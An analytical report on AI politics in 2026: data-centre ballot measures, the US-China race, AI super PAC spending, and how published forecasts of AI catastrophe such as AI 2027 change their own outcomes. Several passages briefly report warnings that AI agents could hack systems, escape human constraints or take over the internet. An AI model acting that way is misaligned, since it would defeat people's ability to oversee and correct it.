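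The towns were not a random sample either, because campaigners put measures on the ballot where opposition was already strong. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, but in a statewide Ohio poll, 55% opposed building data centres in their community.

This result is roughly what the experiments on messages suggested, since the danger that got people to vote on AI was the one they found concrete and close to home. The votes may still slow AI down, because many of the measures limit new data centres to 25 megawatts or halt approvals for a fixed period such as 180 days, which makes it harder to add computing power. The measures also make existing data centres more valuable, because owners face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Restrictions that began as a protest against technology companies could benefit the companies that had already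 built data centres.

The elections may also have changed votes in Washington. On 9 November, six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect households from the costs of powering data centres. Towns in nine states had just voted to restrict data centres, which gave senators a new reason to support the bill. But senators had other reasons too, because the bill would also change federal permits for construction, and Husted had lost his seat, so Democrats no longer risked helping him keep it.

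Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Some of them want a special House committee on AI that can subpoena companies, though LaCasse notes that colleagues on the committees that already oversee AI may resist. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that some Republicans may help Democrats legislate, but that Trump still resists anything that might slow the industry down.

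## The race with China and the political reaction to AI warnings

President Trump resists slowing the AI industry down partly because he thinks China would pull ahead. His argument and the warnings about AI both rest on the belief that it could become dangerously powerful. Someone who thinks AI might soon be able to shut down a country's computers could conclude that nobody should build it yet, or that a hostile government must not have it first. Many people in Washington have drawn the second conclusion about China, and OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google.

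Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its own successors. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the Hugging Face hack, and he thought such agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Now he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers in democratic countries to agree on limits on the pace of development, and governments to seek an agreement that included China.

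In the same essay he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The replies came within two days. Chinese officials took the call for restraint as a plan to hold China back. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States.

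### How two countries talk each other into a race

Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees aggression and responds in kind, and the response confirms the first country's fears. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for writing about China without mentioning this dilemma.

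A mistaken belief in a race can partly come true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the United States and China would each spend 10 units on AI if it had no rival, and each adds half of what it thinks the other is spending. Both settle at 20. American analysts then start to overestimate Chinese spending by 10 units, and report 30. The United States spends more, China responds, and spending settles at about 27 units in the United States and 23 in China. The mistake has raised Chinese spending by about 3 units, much less than the 10 the analysts reported.

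Now suppose each country adds nine tenths of the other's spending. Both settle at 100. When the analysts wrongly report that China is spending 110, American spending climbs to about 147 and China's to about 143, far more than the false report claimed. So the danger depends less on the size of the original mistake than on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, traces the sequence of events from 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off China's access to advanced chips.

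China then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that each side's measures justify the other's next ones. She adds that if a government believes the leader in AI will dominate for good, and that it can't catch up itself, it has a reason to stop everyone else, for instance by disrupting the production of advanced chips. She still agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival lead.

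The fund is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it looks. It was China's third chip fund in ten years, so Beijing was probably going to build up the industry anyway, and the controls may only have sped that up.

The race with China has affected arguments about AI more visibly than budgets. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, because China would not have put similar restrictions on its own companies. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made controls on chips "even more existentially important". That summer the White House published a plan whose first line described a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety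 rules.

### How often the press describes a race

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, tried to measure this way of talking by searching more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It looked for phrases like "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent", which present AI as a competition between governments or companies. The number of articles using this competition frame grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

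A follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with three others, which present AI as a source of wealth, a threat to jobs or a weapon out of control.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
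| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Imbrie and colleagues concluded that outlets for general readers converged on the competition frame while specialist ones became more varied. They suggest that foreign-policy experts adopted a harder tone between 2012 and 2015, which then spread to everyone else. The figures support a milder conclusion. About 97% of the articles used none of the four frames. The competition frame was the most common of the four, but its share in this larger collection also peaked in 2015 and then levelled off, so later growth in race talk came from growth in the number of articles about AI.

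The count also includes a lot of ordinary business rivalry. Three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30%. Many of those releases probably promised customers an edge over competitors and had nothing to do with China.

The killer-robots frame comes closest to a count of warnings, because its search terms included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". Its share peaked in 2015, as the competition frame's did, and the two were almost equally common that year. The shared peak would be consistent with warnings and talk of competition encouraging each other. But the jobs frame also peaked in 2015, so journalists may simply have written about AI more dramatically while it was new. Both CSET studies end before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since.

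### Who uses the argument

Transformer describes how tech executives and companies have invoked competition with China to seek government support or oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website that warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request, including looser copyright rules.

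Companies have also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says that America will stay ahead by refusing to sell China advanced chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

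These examples show that companies used the argument, but not that it changed any vote. Schiff's study of tweets found no sign that Congress was following the public's interest in competition, which would be consistent with the idea having spread through lobbyists and officials. The newsletter Transformer is not neutral either, since its main funder, as it discloses, is Coefficient Giving.

Transformer's most awkward evidence for its own side concerns the origin of the 2022 chip controls. Citing WIRED, it traces them to several officials who had worked together at CSET and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Coefficient Giving had also funded CSET. People who took the dangers of AI unusually seriously therefore helped to write the policy that China regards as an attack, although CSET had warned in 2021 that talk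 of a race could undermine cooperation on safety.

### China's real ambitions and the reasons for the controls

The claim that the United States is in an AI race with China is useful to lobbyists, but it may also be true. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to explore ways to develop general AI. The Korea Times reported that, by some measures, Chinese models are now as capable as American ones.

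Transformer's article accepts that China wants to lead in AI but disputes that it is racing to AGI, a narrower argument than the title suggests. The government's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The distinction matters because the strongest reason for racing is that whoever builds AGI first will dominate for good, and that reason does not apply to better factory software.

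The controls also had security reasons unrelated to AGI, since armies and spies can use advanced chips. American companies complain of distillation too, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. When US agencies made similar accusations, China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is common and that Washington wants a monopoly.

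Anthropic estimates that closing the loopholes in export controls would give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. This is the best argument that the controls improve safety, because a country two years ahead can spend a year on testing, which a country two months ahead probably can't do. But someone has to decide to use the lead for testing, and Trump has shown little interest in doing so. The controls also give China a reason to hurry. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, which often charge less, though that doesn't make its estimate wrong.

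### Alarm in Beijing

Chinese officials have also warned about AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software flaws on a large scale, threatening China's infrastructure. This fear of foreign AI gives China a reason to build more of its own.

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a different kind of warning in an essay on global AI governance. The essay said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. If Chinese leaders believe it,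 restraint by either country would make the other safer, which is not true of Chen's fear.

Attention to danger can therefore spread between rivals, as suspicion can, though an essay in a party journal is not binding. The two governments have also agreed on steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. They were already considering official talks on AI in the spring, so the alarm in September may have sped up the hotline rather than caused it.

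### Money for and against regulation

In the United States, some of the people who expected AI warnings to become laws organised to prevent it. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Billionaires who fund such groups say they want to keep America from losing to China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

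Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had punished unfriendly candidates in 2024 to warn others. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-sponsored a state law requiring AI companies to report safety incidents. The group spent about $8 million against him, and Public First, an advocacy group partly funded by Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the $8 million seems to have gained little beyond warning other candidates.

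The warning reached donors as well as politicians. Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, told her he started giving when he saw Leading the Future raise money. He did not want politicians to keep quiet for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First's organisers gave the same explanation when they announced the total raised by its non-profit arm in June. Fundraisers like to present themselves as the answer to an enemy, and many donors cared about AI risk long before 2025, so Leading the Future probably explains only part of the total.

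Leading the Future's own fundraising stalled. It had said Brockman and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they did not give the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) describes a June message in which Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the group had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more. Staff had criticised his donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival, the Guardrails Alliance.

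Brockman probably made his decision earlier than NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* suggests, which places it after the Bores race. His message came ten days after OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group, and staff had seen a preview of that statement on 1 June, as Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. This is a clearer case of staff pressure than *Pacing the Frontier* because here an executive gave something up.

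Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and in October a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted donating. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, blame the staff revolt and the summer's hacks, which left the group defending positions that voters disliked. The network still held more than $20 million.

Political spending on AI also increased attention to AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's groups had made the technology "a more visible issue for voters". WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reported that advertisements against Bores seemed mostly to raise his profile. Safety donors could set off the same reaction. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that newly rich AI staff will galvanise their opponents if they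 put their money into a few conspicuous groups. Trump's allies had already begun to attack Anthropic and the donors around it by the time Curi wrote.

### What the money achieved in November

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

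On these figures Leading the Future did better, with 85% of its candidates elected against 59%, but it had chosen many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's network mostly lost where it took risks. Together with a closely linked super PAC, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats won across the country that night, so AI money may have had little to do with her defeat either.

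Donations did not reliably secure agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. It also spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

Public First can point to the wins of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws and will sit in the House. Their expertise may matter more than their two votes out of 435. But nearly a quarter of the group's spending went to Bores, who lost, and the swing to the Democrats would have helped many of its other candidates anyway.

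The argument about racing China didn't win many votes. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." An argument that works on officials can evidently fail with people worried about their electricity bills.

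Leading the Future may still get much of what it wanted, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that any AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. But Congress had passed no general AI law before the group existed, and the group's spending did not cause that earlier inaction.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei published a more detailed plan in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He again rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed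 to restrain.

The charge is plausible on its face, because a company that can afford hundreds of compliance staff suffers less from paperwork than a start-up does, and a slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are already so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. The support of Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis for Amodei's first essay doesn't settle the matter, because a slowdown would help leading companies keep their position and also give trailing companies time to catch up.

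Other evidence counts against Sacks's charge. OpenAI's president and one of its investors paid to fight regulation, which would be odd if the leading companies expected to profit from it. Large companies also accounted for much of the stock-market loss after Biden's 2023 safety order. The charge would be easiest to judge from the text of a bill. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI most, at least at first, while requiring every developer to hold a licence would protect them. A law could also make AI safer even if it enriched Anthropic.

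Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so pushes others to race, while the safety standards it hopes they will copy are "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that Anthropic is best able to pull other companies towards better practices when it leads the field, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

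## Forecasts of AI catastrophe that change the outcome

Amodei warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, an outcome he was trying to prevent. His forecast would be self-defeating if companies slowed down because of it, and self-fulfilling if rivals took it as a reason to hurry. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can publish a correct forecast about AI.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the same difficulty in 1928, when he argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that affect their own targets, gives the example of drivers who fill up a road after a traffic service shows that it is clear.

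### The figure that comes true

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon about elections, where a published poll can help the leading candidate if voters like to back a winner, or the trailing one if they feel sorry for the underdog. All three reasoned that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction in advance, and that some figure will then come true even after everyone has heard it.

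A forecaster can publish a probability that proves accurate even after the public reacts to it, provided that the outcome responds continuously to the published figure, so that a slightly different forecast leads to a slightly different outcome. A square graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the probability that the forecaster publishes, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the probability that follows. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The public's reaction is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, because the diagonal runs from corner to corner, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. If the forecaster publishes the probability at that point, the same probability follows.

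Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 30% if nobody hears a forecast. If a forecast of P is published and readers respond by taking care, the chance might fall to 0.30 − 0.5P. Publishing 30% would then lower the chance to 15%, making the forecast wrong. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 20%, the solution to P = 0.30 − 0.5P. If readers instead race to build AI first, the chance might rise to 0.30 + 0.5P. Publishing 30% would then raise it to 45%, and the only forecast that stays accurate is 60%.

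| Published figure | Chance of disaster if readers take care | Chance of disaster if readers race |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 15% | 45% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the model of attention, with 0.30 replacing s and the reaction, −0.5 or +0.5, replacing g. If readers respond by racing, the correct public figure is three times what it would be if they took care. The forecaster therefore has to know which they will do, and people who argue about AI warnings disagree about this.

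The forecaster also has to know how many people will believe the forecast. If half the readers ignore it, the figure that stays true after publication rises from 20% to 24% if readers are careful and falls from 60% to 40% if they race. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may therefore never find the correct figure, even if one exists.

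A traffic service can find the right figure by trial and error because it makes a new forecast every few minutes. With careful readers, a forecaster who starts at 30% and publishes each resulting chance as the next forecast would go to 15%, then 22.5%, then about 19%, and eventually settle at 20%. This works only if readers react weakly enough. If the chance were 0.30 − 1.5P, where P is the published forecast, the correct figure would be 12%, but publishing 30% would reduce the chance to zero, publishing zero would return it to 30%, and the forecasts would alternate between the two forever. Forecasters cannot use trial and error for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

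There may also be no correct forecast to publish if the response to it changes suddenly at some threshold. If governments halted AI development whenever a leading forecast exceeded 10%, and a halt cut the chance of disaster from 30% to 2%, any forecast up to 10% would be too low and any higher forecast would be too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles such jumps by letting the forecaster choose partly at random, so that forecasts match outcomes on average. In the example, publishing 10% two times in seven and slightly more the rest of the time would lead to a disaster in about 10% of cases. Matching outcomes on average is useful for a hospital that predicts heart disease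 in thousands of patients, but it means little for a single forecast about humanity.

Perdomo's other result is that accurate forecasts of this kind are often undesirable. In the racing case, a published forecast of 60% is exactly right, but it doubles the danger, which would have been 30% had nothing been published. In the careful case, the same forecast is badly wrong because publishing it removes the danger completely. Forecasters who care more about the outcome than about their record therefore have a reason to exaggerate when they expect people to respond with caution. Readers who suspect this will discount the warnings, making them less effective.

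Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Among trackers, a forecast that everybody believes can come true even if no private forecast could have been correct, because people learn from it what to expect of one another. AI companies that hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry resemble trackers. The comparison is loose, since his model describes many small actors and the AI race has a few large ones.

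When people act on a tracker's forecast, several different figures may come true. If a respected forecaster puts the chance of a bank run at zero, nobody runs, and if the forecaster says 100%, everybody does. A forecaster paid for accuracy would do equally well with either figure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests having AI models treat the outcome as fixed while choosing a forecast. The model then has no reason to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict, though the forecast it settles on still depends on its initial forecast.

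### AI 2027 and the charge that it encouraged a race

The best-known public forecast of AI catastrophe is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence before the end of 2027. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, and a small group of technology executives and government officials ends up with most of the power.

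The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave the event a 50% chance of happening, had moved to 2028 before publication, and that the other authors' medians were later. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario.

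The most likely year can come before the median year because a story about the most likely course of events leaves out anything that probably won't happen. For example, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest might each have a 30% chance of happening. None of them belongs in the most likely story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one occurs and delays AI.

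The AI Futures Project seems to have wanted to provoke debate as well as alarm. Its *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* invited sceptics to bet against the group and welcomed a reader's rival scenario. Co-author Eli Lifland told a critic that this was "exactly the sort of disagreement that we were aiming to draw out". In an interview with Kokotajlo, newsletter writer Jasmine Sun presented scenario-writing as a method of both truth-seeking and advocacy. Doing both is hard if the most accurate figures are not the ones most likely to lead to a good outcome.

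Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and its authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Its most powerful known reader is Vice President JD Vance. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," referring to Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. Vance did not say that it had changed his mind. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

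Critics take that interview as a sign that people in Washington read AI 2027 as a story about competition with China, although it was intended as a story about unsafe AI. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, criticized it more broadly. She argued that AI 2027 made frightening outcomes "seem unavoidable" and buried the points at which people could act, which would lead readers to race and make those outcomes more likely.

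The charge that AI 2027 fed the race with China is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Two months before it appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". American officials had been describing a race with China since well before 2025, so the scenario cannot have given them the idea, though it may have made their fear more vivid by putting dates on it.

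The team's early replies dealt with tariffs, research bottlenecks and the chance of China catching up, and did not answer the charge that they were encouraging a race. Their fullest answer is the sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI development and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of safety work. The sequel answers Huang's complaint about missing choices fairly well, since it gives readers something to ask their governments for. But it came out more than a year after the first scenario, and it does not show what effect the first one had in the meantime.

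AI 2027 also forecast that in 2027 only 4% of Americans would name AI when Gallup, the polling company, asked for the country's most important problem, citing in support the 1% that climate change had recently received. If this forecast were right, readers would do little, and a forecaster could almost ignore the feedback. The rise in the share of Americans who call AI a political priority makes that assumption less safe than it was in 2025.

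### Forecasts with conditions

The AI Futures Project has kept revising its dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the earlier model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates slightly again in August. The longer dates suggest that the group does not publish forecasts only to frighten people.

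On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

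The forecast holds only "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The two are consistent because the forecast describes what its writers expect if nobody acts on their proposal.

A condition of this kind solves part of the problem that Morgenstern raised. A forecaster who says "30% if people carry on as they are" is still right after careful readers have cut the chance to 15%, and doesn't need to know how many people will listen. If the forecaster adds a second figure, such as "15% if they take more care", readers can also see how much caution would reduce the risk.

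The November condition protects the forecast against only one of the two reactions. If the post led companies to slow down, the forecast would no longer apply, but if it led them to hurry, the condition would still hold and AI might arrive on schedule partly because of the post. The meaning of "substantial" is also unclear. A company could delay a model by a month for extra tests, and people could disagree about whether that was enough.

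Conditional forecasts can also make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose AI turns out to be very dangerous in 20 of 100 possible futures. In those 20, governments notice and pause development, which lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 30%. In the other 80, nobody pauses and the chance is 10%. An honest forecaster would report a 30% chance if governments pause and a 10% chance if they don't, and a careless reader would conclude that pausing is dangerous. The chance is higher with a pause because governments pause only in the futures where AI is very dangerous. A useful forecast has to estimate how much a pause would change the chance of disaster in the same future.

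Some forecasters already focus on conditional forecasts. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, estimated how much AI progress would accelerate if models passed particular tests by 2027. Once those tests are run, anyone can see which condition was met. The AI Futures Project also said it would most like to bet on conditional claims, such as what would follow if AI began to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028.

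Other observers doubt the November dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that fail if events take longer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If companies carry on at full speed through 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecast was wrong.

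### Credit for disasters that never happen

The forecast would be much harder to judge if companies did slow down and 2027 were uneventful. The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example of this difficulty. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing them, at a cost of roughly $100 billion in the United States alone, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, noting that countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also escaped serious trouble. Defenders replied that the repairs had prevented the failures, and that less prepared countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

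If people make repairs to prevent a disaster and none happens, that is very weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose someone thinks the danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that a real danger has a 50% chance of causing disaster without repairs and a 5% chance with them. If nobody makes repairs and nothing happens, this person should lower the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 33%. If everybody makes repairs and nothing happens, it should fall only to about 49%. Critics therefore can't treat the lack of a disaster after repairs as strong evidence that the danger was imaginary, and defenders can't treat it as proof that the repairs were needed.

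Engineers could investigate whether repairs had prevented year 2000 computer failures by comparing repaired systems with unrepaired ones. If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, researchers will have no world without the slowdown to compare with ours.

Forecasters can also use this problem to excuse a failed prediction, since they can always find a delayed product or a new rule and claim that it prevented the catastrophe. They could prevent this by writing down beforehand what would count as a slowdown, and by predicting events that would come before any disaster. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked such early predictions when they graded the scenario's figures for 2025, and the figures did not do well.

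A politician who slows AI down faces lost growth and angry companies, and may get no credit for preventing a disaster because nobody sees it happen. This gives officials a reason to wait for visible harm. Each apparent false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning. In the example, a forecast of 30% cuts the chance of disaster to 15%, but if half of the careful readers stop listening after one false alarm, the same forecast cuts it only to 22.5%.

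## Why attention indicators lose their meaning when people act on them

A count of searches or newspaper articles doesn't come with a stated condition, as a forecast can (for example, "if companies carry on as they are"). Readers therefore have to work out how much of the count reflects the danger and how much reflects what people have already done about it. Separating the two gets harder once people act on the count. News about a rising count can raise it further, and groups that want it higher or lower can try to move it. An effective response can also remove the harm that the count was supposed to track, which makes a useful indicator look useless.

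### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate flu levels in the United States. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), give the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms and come out about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared some 50 million search terms with past official figures and kept the few dozen that matched best.

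Google's engineers had only 1,152 official data points, so some search terms were bound to match them by chance. The engineers threw out searches about high-school basketball, which rise in the same months as flu. Lazer (2014) and three colleagues called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector" because it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season. Google revised the model that year.

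In mid-January 2013 the revised Google Flu Trends model estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the official figure was 4.52%. In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google concluded that heavy news coverage of flu had made worried people search for it, whether or not they were ill. They had seen this on a small scale in 2008, when a New York Times article about the service mentioned one of its search terms and searches for that term rose immediately. They had built a filter to remove such spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but it did not remove the extra searches in the winter of 2012–13 because they continued all season.

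Lazer and colleagues accepted that news coverage "may have been a factor" but doubted that it was the main one. Google's flu estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, probably longer than a media panic would last. The 2009 model had also worked despite the coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and of swine flu. They thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

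In both explanations, attention produces more attention. In Google's account this happens through journalists, and in the other through search suggestions, which Google bases largely on what other people have searched for, so popular searches become more popular.

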